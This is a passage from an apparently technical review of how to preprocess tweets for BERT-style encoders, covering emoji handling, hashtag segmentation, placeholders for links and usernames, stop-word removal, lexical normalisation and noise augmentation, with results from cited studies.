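Unicode, the organisation that standardises emojis, gives each one a short name and search keywords. Programs that translate emojis into words usually insert only the name. Names for the same emoji can differ in strength between languages. The emoji that Pota and colleagues translated as "angry face" in Italian is called "pouting face" in English, which suggests sulking more than anger.

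An emoji's name also describes what the picture shows rather than what people mean by it. Delobelle and Berendt give the example of the peach emoji, which often stands for buttocks, a meaning BERT could not get from a description of the fruit. A vector learned from posts could reflect both uses, and the attention layers could then use context to distinguish them.

Irony makes the problem worse. Suppose someone writes "Great, another delay" and adds a slightly smiling face. Readers can tell from the smile that the writer is annoyed, but translating the emoji into words adds "smiling" to a sentence that already has "great". A model trained on edited prose would then rate the post as more positive than it would without the emoji. It would have to learn from labelled examples that this face often follows complaints.

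BERT can learn how people use an emoji from its name as well as from a special token, provided that every emoji has a different name. With enough examples, it could learn that "slightly smiling face" can signal irony. The information is permanently lost only when a program gives several emojis the same label. If the slightly smiling face and the grinning face both become "smiling face", training cannot recover the difference between irony and delight that the two emojis conveyed.

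Deleting an ambiguous emoji can work better than keeping it. In the 2018 experiment on emotions, accuracy rose when the researchers removed the confused face or the smiling face with a drop of sweat. They suggest that these emojis express emotions outside the set the system had to choose from. The loudly crying face also helped less than the milder crying face, although it seems to show a stronger emotion, possibly because people use it for laughter as well as grief.

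## Should hashtags, mentions and links be split, replaced or removed?

A hashtag has no spaces, so the tokeniser splits it using a rule that doesn't depend on where the words begin. In "#themenu", for example, BERT's cleaning program first separates the hash sign, because it counts as punctuation. WordPiece then matches the longest vocabulary entry at the start of "themenu", which is "theme", leaving "nu". As a result, BERT doesn't receive "the" or "menu", although both are common words.

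In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content*, Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a WordPiece vocabulary from tweets posted in 2013 and applied it to tweets from 2014. It split "#unesco" into "#un", "##es" and "##co". The hash sign stays attached to "un" because this vocabulary, unlike BERT's original one, contains pieces that begin with it.

Splitting a hashtag in the right places doesn't solve every problem. The same researchers split "#ItsComingHome", which football fans use about winning the World Cup, into "Its", "Coming" and "Home", none of which refers to football. WordPiece would also treat the second and third words as continuation pieces, which have different vectors from the ordinary words "coming" and "home". If its vocabulary has no continuation piece for "coming", it splits the word further.

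### Words, topics and attitudes

Whether a hashtag matters depends on its role in the post. Some hashtags are part of the sentence, as in "love this #awesome view", and deleting them removes a word the sentence needs. Others, such as "#oscars" and "#nfl", name a topic. A sentiment classifier can often work without these topic tags, but a program that sorts posts by subject can't.

Other hashtags state an attitude, sometimes the only clear one in the post. Pota and colleagues give the example of an Italian tweet about a school reform called "la buona scuola" ("the good school"). The tweet contrasts the "good school" with the "true school" and ends with "#noallabuonascuola" ("no to the good school"). BERT rated the tweet positive until a program split the hashtag into words, making "no" a separate word. Before the split, BERT more likely received misleading fragments than the unknown words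 the researchers describe, because WordPiece can build almost any string of ordinary letters from smaller pieces.

Studies treat hashtags very differently. *Comparative sentiment analysis of public perception* (2025), a study of tweets about monkeypox and COVID-19, deletes every hashtag as unnecessary. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Stance Detection via Adversarial Language Adaptation* (2024) deletes only the hash sign, so that sentences stay whole. *Comparison of pretrained transformer-based models for influenza and COVID-19 detection* deletes hashtags at the end of a tweet and removes only the sign from those in the middle. This is a simple way to separate hashtags used as words from those used as topic labels, but it would also delete an opinion such as "#noallabuonascuola" ("no to the Good School") if it came at the end of a tweet.

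### How a program finds the words

Researchers call the splitting of a hashtag into words segmentation. Maddela, Xu and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019), in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation*, collected 12,594 English hashtags and found that about 53% contained more than one word. One of their harder examples is "#songsonghaddafisitunes", meaning "songs on Ghaddafi's iTunes". Their program handles it in four steps:

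1. It generates candidates. A space could go in any of the 21 gaps between the 22 letters, which allows 2^21, or about 2.1 million, different splits. A search keeps the ten most promising.
2. It scores them with a simple language model trained on 1.1 billion tweets. The model estimates how likely each word is after the words before it, and the program adds up the logarithms of those probabilities.
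3. A small neural network compares the candidates in pairs. Besides the language model's scores, it uses the length of the words and whether they appear in dictionaries or Wikipedia titles.
4. The program adds up each candidate's results against the other nine and chooses the one with the highest total.

To train the network, the researchers counted how many single-character edits separate each candidate from the correct split, "songs on ghaddafi s itunes". "Songs on ghaddafis itunes" is one edit away because it lacks one space, while "songs on ghaddafisi tunes" is three edits away. The network learns to score the first higher, by a wider margin than if the second were only two edits away.

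Some hashtags are ambiguous even to people. In one tweet, "#lionhead" referred to Lionhead, a video game company, but an earlier dataset labelled it "lion head". Language models that score familiar words higher tend to split such names, while those that penalise rare words less tend to leave them whole. The program therefore estimates whether a hashtag contains one word or several, and uses that estimate to decide which kind of score to weight more heavily.

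The splitter found the correct split for 92.4% of 9,447 test hashtags, but only 82.1% of those with more than three words. Leaving every hashtag in one piece would be right 55.5% of the time, and people reached 98.6%.

### GPT-2, BERT and harder hashtags

*Zero-Shot Hashtag Segmentation for Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (Rodrigues, Inuzuka and colleagues, 2021) uses existing language models to split hashtags, without training them on hashtags. The program adds one space at a time and keeps the best candidates for the next round. For "beamsearch", the first round gives "beam search" a score of 0.54, the unsplit form 0.41 and "be amsearch" 0.15.

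GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI, was far better at this scoring than BERT. On Test-STAN, a set of 1,108 hashtags, GPT-2's first choice was correct 75.9% of the time and BERT's 41.9%. Maddela and colleagues found that about 51% of these hashtags need no splitting, so leaving them all whole would have been more accurate than using BERT.

The difference probably comes from how the two models score a phrase. GPT-2 predicts each token from those before it, so multiplying the probabilities gives a probability for the whole phrase. BERT doesn't provide one, so the program has to hide one token at a time and add up how well BERT predicts each from the rest. This may reward bad splits, because when a nonsense word consists of several tokens, the visible ones make the hidden one easy to guess.

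BERT's scores still helped when the program gave them limited weight in choosing between GPT-2's top two candidates, raising accuracy to 84.3%. When the program used only BERT's scores to make that choice, accuracy fell to 45.2%.

Both systems did worse on Kodali, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *HashSet* (2022), a collection built largely from Indian tweets. It has 1,901 hashtags split by hand and 332,166 split automatically at their capital letters. On the hand-split part, the GPT-2 system split 56.7% of hashtags correctly, and the ranker from Maddela and colleagues split 41.9% correctly.

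The ranker's score is doubtful. Annotators building the collection found the correct split among the ten best from Maddela and colleagues' system for 76% of the hashtags, but the share in the published results is only 48%. The rerun also scored 63.8% on much the same hashtags for which Maddela and colleagues had reported 92.4%, so the setup or the scoring probably differed.

Kodali and colleagues blame names for most of the errors, because about 77% of the hashtags that the systems failed to split contained one, but so did 74% of all the hashtags in the collection. Non-English words better explain the GPT-2 system's errors. They occur in 12% of all the hashtags but in 34% of those for which the system's ten best splits didn't include the correct one.

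Capitals make hashtags much easier to split. On 20,000 hashtags written like "#WeLoveApples", the GPT-2 system was right 72.5% of the time with capitals and 47.4% in lowercase. The reference answers came from splitting at the capitals, so a rule that does the same would have scored 100%. The rule fails on tags like "#CostofViraatvacation", but about 43% of the hashtags in the original collection were written like "#WeLoveApples", so it makes sense to apply it before trying a language model. With uncased BERT, the splitting has to happen before the cleaning program converts the text to lowercase.

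### Does splitting help the classifier?

Maddela and colleagues also tested whether splitting hashtags improved sentiment analysis. They used 3,384 tweets with hashtags that their program had split, and prepared three versions of each. Their main measure was average recall across the positive, negative and neutral classes.

| Treatment of hashtags | Average recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 60.2% | 54.2% |
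| Kept as one word, without the hash sign | 62.3% | 58.6% |
| Split into words | 64.3% | 58.6% |

Removing hashtags was clearly the worst choice. Splitting them raised average recall by two points but left accuracy unchanged, so it helped with some classes and hurt others. Over all 12,284 test tweets, most of which had nothing to split, average recall rose by 0.5 points.

The classifier was a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word after another, and it relied on a dictionary of positive and negative words. The word "crap" matches an entry in such a dictionary, but the unsplit hashtag "#cutoutthecrap" does not. BERT receives even an unsplit hashtag in pieces, so it may gain less from splitting.

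The same three-way comparison with a BERT-type encoder is hard to find. The best place to look is probably *Multilingual evaluation of pre-processing for BERT-based sentiment analysis of tweets* (Pota and Esposito, 2021), which tested many cleaning operations with BERT on English and Italian tweets.

Rodrigues and colleagues provide a partial substitute. They split the hashtags in tweets in five languages, translated everything into English, and ran sentiment classifiers on two versions, one with the translated hashtag words rejoined and one with them separated by spaces. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT) and a large RoBERTa.

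| Original language | DistilBERT, joined | DistilBERT, separate | RoBERTa, joined | RoBERTa, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 66.7 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| German | 69.8 | 70.2 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Hindi | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| Italian | 72.4 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| Spanish | 79.1 | 79.7 | 84.8 | 83.9 |

Separating the words in hashtags raised DistilBERT's score by 1.6 points on average and lowered RoBERTa's by 0.6. DistilBERT was trained for sentiment only on film reviews, while this RoBERTa was also trained on labelled tweets, which probably included many joined hashtags. This difference in training can't be the whole explanation, because the score of a second RoBERTa, fine-tuned only on film reviews, changed by no more than half a point in any language. The test used machine translation, which adds its own errors, and left out neutral tweets.

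Other studies test removal but not splitting. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) tested it on 1,000 hand-labelled tweets. For a RoBERTa trained on tweets, deleting only the hash sign raised average recall from 62.4% to 64.0%, deleting only runs of three or more hashtags outside the sentence raised it to 64.5%, and doing both raised it to 65.9%. A multilingual model trained on tweets gained at most half a point from any of these changes.

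In *Catch Me If You Can* (2022), people edited tweets to hide the writer's opinion from classifiers. Removing hashtags turned a correct BERT prediction into a wrong one in 19% of cases, and turning ordinary words into hashtags did so in 10%. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets was much less sensitive to these edits. These rates come from deliberate attempts to mislead the models, so routine cleaning should cause fewer errors.

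Hashtags alone can also give a model too little information. *Intentonomy* (2020), a study of why people post particular images, found that BERT did about as well as random guessing when given only hashtags. With a different set of word vectors, splitting the hashtags into phrases worked better than using pieces of the whole tag.

Another option is to give popular hashtags their own tokens. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues did this for 15,000 hashtags and continued BERT's pre-training on 45 million tweets. When the model had to predict which of 16 country hashtags belonged to a tweet, F1 was 0.561 with whole hashtags and 0.314 with split ones. For detecting offensive tweets, whole hashtags scored slightly lower, at 0.491 against 0.506. The country task was unusually favourable to whole hashtags because its answers were hashtags, and related hashtags are strong clues to them.

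Hashtags kept as whole tokens also go out of date. The researchers compared the 40,000 most common hashtags of different years and reported a shift of 59% between 2013 and 2014. That percentage is out of all the hashtags in either year's list, so the share of 2013 hashtags that dropped out of the top 40,000 is lower, at about 42%. By 2019, about 64% of them had dropped out.

For an ordinary BERT classifier, the evidence favours deleting the hash sign, splitting the tag at capitals and keeping the words. A trained segmenter is worth testing if many tags are in lowercase and express opinions.

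### When the hashtag gives away the answer

Hashtags should be removed if they determined the labels. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey, describes datasets that label a tweet as sarcastic if it contains "#sarcasm" and as not sarcastic if it doesn't. A classifier that reads the tag can score 100% without learning anything about sarcasm. This is called label leakage, because the input reveals the label. Splitting the hashtag or deleting only its hash sign doesn't help, because the word "sarcasm" remains.

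Deleting the whole tag stops this leak, but the classifier must then predict whether the writer added "#sarcasm" rather than whether the tweet is sarcastic. Some writers add the tag because the joke isn't clear from the words. People whose sarcasm is obvious may leave it out, so their tweets end up in the wrong class. *iSarcasm* (2019) also points out that the tag may be the subject of the tweet, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

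Political hashtags are also unreliable as sentiment labels. *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* (2017) found that only 43% of tweets with "#Imwithher", a slogan of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, were positive about her, and 27% used it sarcastically. Labelling all of these tweets as positive would therefore mislabel most of them.

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) describes a better procedure. The researchers used hashtags to find tweets for or against something, then deleted those hashtags before asking people to label the tweets, so the labels describe the same text that the classifier reads. A classifier could often still predict whether the deleted hashtag was for or against, so many of the hashtags repeated what the rest of the tweet expressed.

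Other hashtags can partly reveal the label, since someone who uses one campaign slogan often adds another. Lists of hashtags are also incomplete. *Wearing Masks Implies Refuting Trump?* (2023) used the 50 most frequent hashtags on each topic to label training data for BERT, and its method treated tweets with any other opinionated hashtag as having no opinion. A fair test of a classifier trained this way needs hand-labelled posts, including some without hashtags.

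### Mentions and links

Links are mostly noise to an encoder. BERT's cleaning program splits an address such as "https://t.co/iRMQ3x5rwf" into nine units at its punctuation marks, and WordPiece then splits the random characters at the end further. A short link can therefore take up more tokens than the sentence before it, and none of them shows what the page is about. A full address may contain useful words, but Pota and colleagues warn that these can conflict with the post's sentiment.

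The usual solution is to replace every link with one placeholder and every username with another. *NLNDE at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) uses "HTTPURL" and "USER", on the grounds that links and usernames have little effect on sentiment. Placeholders preserve a post's structure better than deletion. For example, "@maria is wrong" becomes "USER is wrong", which is still a sentence. The classifier can also still learn that posts with links are more often news or advertising.

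The best replacement string depends on the model. *Plumeria at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022) replaces links with "HTTPURL" and mentions with "@USER" because BERTweet's pre-training data contained those strings. Ordinary BERT would split "HTTPURL" into pieces, so a common word such as "link", or a new token learned during fine-tuning, is a better choice for that model.

Some tasks need the names in mentions. For example, a classifier that measures opinions about particular politicians needs the username in "@senator is a disgrace" to identify the target. *Stock price movement prediction based on Stocktwits investor sentiment using FinBERT* keeps this information by turning each username into "mention_" plus the name and "$AAPL", the symbol for Apple shares, into "cashtag_AAPL". However, a model trained with names can learn to classify posts by the account mentioned instead of the text. If most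 training posts that mention a certain politician are abusive, the model may flag a polite question to that politician.

Usernames also identify people, many of whom never chose to be in a dataset. Replacing private users' names by default is therefore sensible, keeping only those of the public figures or companies that the task is about. Numbered placeholders such as "USER1" and "USER2" can preserve who is replying to whom. Replacing names does not make a public post anonymous, since anyone can search for its exact words and find the writer.

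## Does it help to clean or correct the text first?

Replacing links and usernames with placeholders leaves the rest of a post unchanged, but many engineers also delete common words and punctuation, or use lexical normalisation to turn "ppl" into "people". With encoders such as BERT, deleting words rarely helps, and correcting them helps mainly when the posts are very noisy and the model learned its task from standard text.

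### Stop words and stems

Stop words are very common words such as "the", "is" and "of". People began deleting them when they used simpler classifiers, which counted the words in a text and ignored their order. Deleting stop words can still help these classifiers. In *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024) removed stop words from IMDB film reviews, and the accuracy of logistic regression, one such classifier, rose from 79.8% to 83.3%.

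They also tested the pre-trained transformers RoBERTa, ELECTRA and XLNet. Besides removing stop words, they tried lowercasing and stemming, which reduces words to their stems, so "different colors" becomes "differ color". They trained each model five times on each version of the text. The table gives the median accuracy in per cent for the film reviews and for PCL, a set of short news passages in which the model has to recognise patronising language.

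| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Lowercased | Stop words removed | Stemmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| XLNet, IMDB | 88.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| ELECTRA, IMDB | 88.8 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa, PCL | 83.4 | 81.6 | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| XLNet, PCL | 83.7 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| ELECTRA, PCL | 83.2 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |

Stemming lowered scores by three to four points every time. It probably hurts performance the same way a misspelling does, because a stem such as "happi" (from "happy") isn't a word.

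Removing stop words made almost no difference on the film reviews, but it lowered all three models' scores on PCL (patronising and condescending language) by between 0.7 and 2.6 points. The PCL results don't support Siino and colleagues' conclusion that transformers don't seem to need stop words. A patronising remark may depend on small words such as "these" and "them", while a long review contains plenty of other evidence. Many lists of stop words also include "not", and deleting it turns "not good" into "good".

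ELECTRA's gains from lowercasing are odd, because its public English version is uncased and its tokeniser should lowercase the text anyway. Either the gains are due to chance, or the experiment's software had switched that step off.

The study's claim that the choice of cleaning steps can change accuracy by up to 25% greatly exaggerates the effect of cleaning, because some of the training runs evidently failed. The figure comes from XLNet on the film reviews, which scored 88.6% with stop words removed and 64.5% after stemming, lowercasing and stop-word removal, in that order. The same three steps in the other five orders gave between 78% and 84%, and single runs in the worst case differed from the median by up to 18 points.

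Transformers were still more sensitive to cleaning than networks trained from scratch. One of those, a convolutional network, scored between 85.3% and 85.7% on the film reviews under all sixteen treatments. It learned its word vectors from the cleaned text, so cleaning could not create a mismatch with earlier training on ordinary sentences.

In *Emotion Detection with Transformers*, Rezapour (2024) reports that removing punctuation or stop words can make transformers worse at classifying emotions, possibly because these models rely on the relations between words.

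*Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, still removes common stop words and keeps only letters, for deep networks as well as simpler classifiers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, more sensibly adjusts the cleaning to the model. Its general procedure includes stemming and a list of about 440 stop words, but BanglaBERT gets only light cleaning, which removes links, hashtags, usernames and extra spaces.

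### Dictionary correction on tweets

Correcting words seems safer than deleting them, since the aim is to give the encoder words it was trained on. *BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020) tested this with two versions of the same tweets. The "soft" version replaced usernames with "@USER" and links with "HTTPURL", and turned emojis into words. The "hard" version made the same changes and also replaced non-standard words using dictionaries from earlier research.

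They fine-tuned five encoders on seven collections of tweets, five times each, and averaged the results. The table shows results for three of the encoders. Scores are accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, F1 for named-entity recognition and irony detection, and average recall for sentiment analysis.

| Task and collection | BERTweet, soft | BERTweet, hard | RoBERTa base, soft | RoBERTa base, hard | XLM-R large, soft | XLM-R large, hard |
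|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Ritter11 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Tagging, ARK | 94.1 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Tagging, Tweebank | 95.2 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Names, WNUT16 | 52.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| Names, WNUT17 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Sentiment, SemEval-2017 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
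| Irony, SemEval-2018 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

Across all five encoders, the dictionaries lowered the score in 29 of 35 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. The largest gain was 0.4 points, for XLM-R large on WNUT17, and the largest loss was 1.3 points, for RoBERTa large on irony.

Taken one at a time, most of these differences are small enough to be chance. But their direction is consistent, especially in tagging, where all fifteen comparisons came out worse with the dictionaries. This suggests that the dictionaries did not improve results and may have made them worse.

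The experiment doesn't show whether soft cleaning helps, because no version of it keeps the original usernames, links and emojis. Its dictionaries also date from 2010 to 2012, and programs for normalising text have improved a great deal since then.

### How a program rewrites words

The simplest normaliser is a lookup table. It records how annotators rewrote each word in the training data and applies the most frequent replacement. If they usually changed "u" to "you", every "u" becomes "you". Words that aren't in the table stay unchanged.

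MoNoise, the leading system before 2021, also proposes replacements for unseen words. It collects candidates from a spelling checker, words with similar vectors and the training data. A classifier then estimates which candidate is right, based partly on how often short sequences of words occur in tweets and Wikipedia.

*ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021* (Samuel and Straka, 2021) describes the system that won that year's MultiLexNorm competition. The system uses ByT5, a generative model that reads and writes text one byte at a time. For each word in a sentence, the program puts a marker before and after the word, and the model writes its standard form. The model can use the whole sentence as context, but a twenty-word tweet needs twenty separate inputs.

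Little annotated data exists for this task, so Samuel and Straka first trained the model on artificial noise. They took clean sentences from Wikipedia and added errors at the rates measured in the real data. In English, for example, they changed "people" to "ppl" 39.7% of the time and dropped apostrophes 46.8% of the time. They then trained the model on the real tweets.

Reading bytes instead of pieces of words greatly improved normalisation. Without the artificial noise, ByT5, which reads bytes, solved 59.2% of the task, while mT5, an otherwise similar model, solved 33.6%. A normaliser that reads pieces of words has the same difficulty with misspellings as the encoder it is meant to help.

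*MultiLexNorm++*, which came out in January 2026, uses a general-purpose language model only where simpler methods fail. Buaphet and colleagues do it in this order:

1. An encoder, XLM-R, marks the words that need changing.
2. The program looks up each marked word in a table. It accepts the replacement only if annotators nearly always chose the same one.
3. For the words that remain, it gives a language model such as GPT-4o the marked word, its sentence and eight solved examples, and asks for the standard form.

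When an encoder first marked the words to correct, 95% less text went through the language model. This also limits unwanted changes, because the language model can't rewrite a word it never receives. But any word the encoder misses stays uncorrected, so even perfect replacements would solve only 85.6% of the task on average.

### Measuring a normaliser

Percentages of the task solved come from a measure called the error reduction rate. Plain accuracy is misleading here, since most words need no change and a program that does nothing looks very good. van der Goot and colleagues therefore measure how much of the possible improvement a program achieves:

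error reduction rate = (accuracy − accuracy of leaving the text alone) / (100% − accuracy of leaving the text alone) × 100

In the English part of MultiLexNorm, 6.9% of words need changing, so leaving the text alone gives an accuracy of 93.1%. A program with a rate of 70.4 closes 70.4% of the gap between that and 100%, which gives an accuracy of 93.1 + 0.704 × 6.9, or about 98.0%. Buaphet and colleagues measured 97.66% for the system with this rate. The small difference would arise if about 7.9% of the words in the test portion needed changing.

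The rate also equals the number of words corrected minus the number of correct words spoiled, all divided by the number of words that needed changing. It falls below zero when a program spoils more words than it corrects.

The table gives the rates from *MultiLexNorm++* for six of its seventeen datasets. ÚFAL here means the byte-level system without the artificial noise, which Buaphet and colleagues left out because such noise is hard to design for new languages.

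| Language | Lookup table | ÚFAL | GPT-4o without lookup | GPT-4o with detection and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.9 | 70.4 | 58.6 | 69.4 |
| Turkish | 15.4 | 57.6 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| Vietnamese | 75.6 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| Thai | 41.9 | 6.9 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| Korean | 6.4 | −2.4 | −12.2 | −8.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 38.3 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 53.5 |

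In English, a table of known replacements beat GPT-4o working without one. People reuse the same abbreviations, and the table records exactly how the annotators wanted them replaced, while GPT-4o has to infer the annotators' rules from eight examples. In German, however, adding the table lowered GPT-4o's rate from 64.5 to 55.0.

ÚFAL and GPT-4o have nearly equal averages overall. ÚFAL does slightly better on the twelve original datasets, with an average of about 60 compared with about 59 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o does better on the five Asian languages, with about 41 compared with about 38. Newer language models may well do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

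### Korean, and models for many languages

Every system except the lookup table made the Korean text worse. ÚFAL had difficulty partly because Korean characters usually take three bytes each, so an average Korean word becomes 9.6 tokens for ByT5, compared with 4.6 for an English word. When Buaphet and colleagues broke Korean characters into parts and wrote them in Latin letters, ÚFAL's rate rose from −2.4 to 4.8. The same approach raised its rate for Thai from 6.9 to 35.4.

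This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o doesn't read single bytes and did even worse. The Korean collection has only 16,618 words, and the encoder that marks words for correction was much less reliable in Korean than in any other language. The researchers also examined GPT-4o's mistakes and found that emotional nuance, hateful words and missing cultural context caused trouble. The posts come from a forum similar to Reddit, where such language is common.

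One way to address a shortage of data is to train one model on several languages. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, September 2026) tested this with a small character-level model and the twelve original datasets, varying the number of languages from one to twelve across 390 training runs.

For ten of the languages, the average error reduction rate was 31.2 when the model learned one language, 31.6 with two and 19.1 with all twelve. The rate for English fell from 38.4 to 8.8. The decline was even steeper when Rahbar kept the total amount of training text constant, so it wasn't caused by a lack of data. The model, with only 1.5 million parameters, seems too small to learn all twelve languages well.

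The results for Spanish and Italian were different. Their rates were always negative, but improved as other languages were added. These two languages have the fewest non-standard words to learn from, about 550 and 920, so any extra examples may have helped.

A larger model could probably handle more languages, as Rahbar acknowledges. Rahbar's model had no pre-training and did much worse than the lookup table even when it learned English alone, so its results don't show that every normaliser should be limited to one or two languages. Samuel and Straka trained a separate ÚFAL model for each dataset, although Rahbar describes the system as a single model for all languages.

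### Why correction can do harm

Even a good normaliser introduces errors. The ÚFAL system's English scores imply that about 79 of every 1,000 words in tweets need changing. The system corrects 62 of these and fails to correct the other 17, but it also changes about seven words that should have been left alone, so nearly a third of the errors in the resulting text are new. The lookup table corrects fewer words, 55, but also wrongly changes fewer, about three.

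Unnecessary changes to the text, which researchers call over-correction, may do more harm than the errors that correction is meant to fix. An encoder splits "tmrw" into odd pieces, but training on tweets can teach it what those pieces mean together. If a dictionary turns "wit" into "with" in "her dry wit", the encoder receives a common word with a well-trained vector and no sign that anything is wrong.

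One entry in the 2021 competition had a rate of −313 on Italian, which means it spoiled at least three correct words for every word that needed changing. The program lowercased everything, but the Italian annotators had treated capitals as part of the standard form.

There also isn't always a single right way to correct a text. Van der Goot and colleagues collected studies in which several people had annotated the same text. Agreement on whether a word needed changing ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When annotators of Italian tweets agreed that a word needed changing, they chose the same replacement only 74% to 78% of the time. Some of the errors counted against a correction program are therefore differences of opinion.

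Correct replacements can also remove the tone that a spelling such as "yesssss" conveys. Nguyen and colleagues explain their results this way and call normalisation a "lossy translation task". The largest losses in their experiment were on irony, where tone matters most. RoBERTa large lost 1.3 points and XLM-R large lost 1.1, but the smaller RoBERTa gained 0.2, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

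The losses also depended on the model's pre-training. Averaged over the seven collections, the dictionaries lowered BERTweet's score by 0.6 points and RoBERTa base's by less than 0.2. The two models have the same design, but BERTweet was pre-trained on tweets, where words like "ppl" and "tmrw" appear in their usual contexts. The dictionaries replaced such words with others that were no easier for BERTweet to process, and made the tweets less like its training data.

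### When correction helps

The best evidence for normalisation comes from parsing. van der Goot and colleagues trained parsers based on XLM-R on standard text in four languages, using three random seeds, then tested them on seven collections of social media posts. They scored the parsers by the share of words connected to the right word with the right grammatical label.

Without normalisation the parsers averaged 62.5%, and with the full ÚFAL system 64.2%. The lookup table reached 63.3%, about half the gain, from a program that needs no neural network. Two English collections explain when the gain is large, and both have versions that people normalised by hand:

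| English collection | Words needing change | Unchanged | Lookup table | ÚFAL | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets selected for their noise | 31% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| Tweebank | 1% | 60.0% | 60.3% | 59.1% | 60.4% |

On the very noisy tweets, ÚFAL gained 4.9 of the 7.1 points available from perfect correction. On Tweebank, perfect correction could add only 0.4 points, and ÚFAL's unnecessary changes lowered the score more than its corrections raised it. The lookup table did better because it changed only words that annotators had changed before.

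Even with perfect correction, both scores stayed far below the parsers' 79% average on standard text, so spelling is only part of what makes tweets hard to parse. Missing punctuation, sentence fragments and hashtags remain after every word is in its standard form.

Part-of-speech tagging also improved, by up to 1.5 points with ÚFAL. This seems to contradict the BERTweet experiment, where XLM-R did slightly worse at the same task after dictionary correction. The most likely reason is the difference in training text. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on tweets, so the models could learn the non-standard words. The parsers and taggers in the other experiment were trained on labelled examples only from standard text, so normalisation made the tweets more like their training data.

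How much normalising helps also depends on how noisy the text is. Only 1% of the words in Tweebank, which appears in both experiments, need a change, so no normaliser could have improved the results there by much.

Bucur, Cosma and Dinu (2021), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Lexical Normalization with Multilingual Transformers*, treat normalisation as translation from informal to standard language, one sentence at a time. They report better results on later tasks with normalised text than with raw text. In the competition's parsing test, however, the gain was less than 0.1 points, and the error reduction rate averaged only 6.7. The approach is still attractive because it isn't limited to one word at a time.

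Most of the evidence that normalisation helps sentiment analysis is older or comes from models other than BERT. The sentiment studies that van der Goot and colleagues cite as showing a benefit date from 2017 and 2019. *A Fast Randomized Algorithm for Massive Text Normalization* (2021) tests its method on tweets with a classifier that adds up one vector per word, with each vector initially set to random numbers. Such a classifier needs normalisation more than BERT does, because it treats "tmrw" and "tomorrow" as unrelated until it has seen enough labelled examples of both.

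The same study also uses GLUE tasks with artificial noise. In 20%, 40% or 60% of the sentences, a program damages one or two characters in every word. A correction program has far more to repair in such text than in ordinary tweets.

Older tests of tagging had another weakness. Van der Goot, Plank and Nissim (2017) pointed out in *To Normalize, or Not to Normalize* that little was known about how normalisation affects tagging when nobody has marked the words that need correcting. Those marks prevent a program from changing words that were already fine, but in practice no one supplies them.

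Correcting text with the ÚFAL method could also take far more computation than classifying it, which matters to a company that chose BERT because it is cheap to run. The smallest ByT5 has 300 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the smaller standard BERT, and the method runs it once per word. A lookup table needs almost no computation, so it is the better method to try first.

### Matching the cleaning to the model

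Most of these results fit the rule that posts should be prepared in the same way as the model's pre-training text. RoBERTa was pre-trained on text with capitals, punctuation and stop words, so posts should keep all three. Posts for BERTweet should get only soft cleaning.

*Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, another 2025 paper with the same main title as the 38-model comparison, trains a version of BERTweet on about half a million posts after lowercasing them and removing emojis, links and usernames. BERTweet learned from hundreds of millions of tweets that contained all of these, so the cleaning discards signals that the model was chosen to handle.

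The rule can also justify heavier changes. Pota and colleagues used an Italian BERT trained on ordinary text, and offered their pipeline as an alternative to training a new model on tweets. Splitting hashtags and replacing emojis with their names makes sense there because it makes tweets more like the text the model was trained on. A lookup table or a byte-level normaliser is also worth testing when a model was trained for its task on standard text and a large share of the words in the posts are non-standard. If the model has already been trained on posts, it is usually better to leave the spelling alone.

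## Does it help to train on noisy text or on social media posts?

An alternative to cleaning posts is to train the model on noisy text, either by fine-tuning it on examples with deliberate errors or by pre-training it on social media posts. Fine-tuning on errors can recover most of the accuracy lost to misspellings, with little loss of accuracy on clean text. Pre-training on posts also raises scores on tweets, but apparently not because the model handles typos better.

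### Adding errors to the training examples

Noise augmentation works like this:

1. An engineer chooses the types of error and a noise rate, ideally to match the posts the model will receive.
2. A program copies the training examples and adds errors to the copies at that rate.
3. Each copy keeps the label of the original, so "teh film was wondreful" still counts as a positive review.
4. The model trains on the clean and altered examples together.

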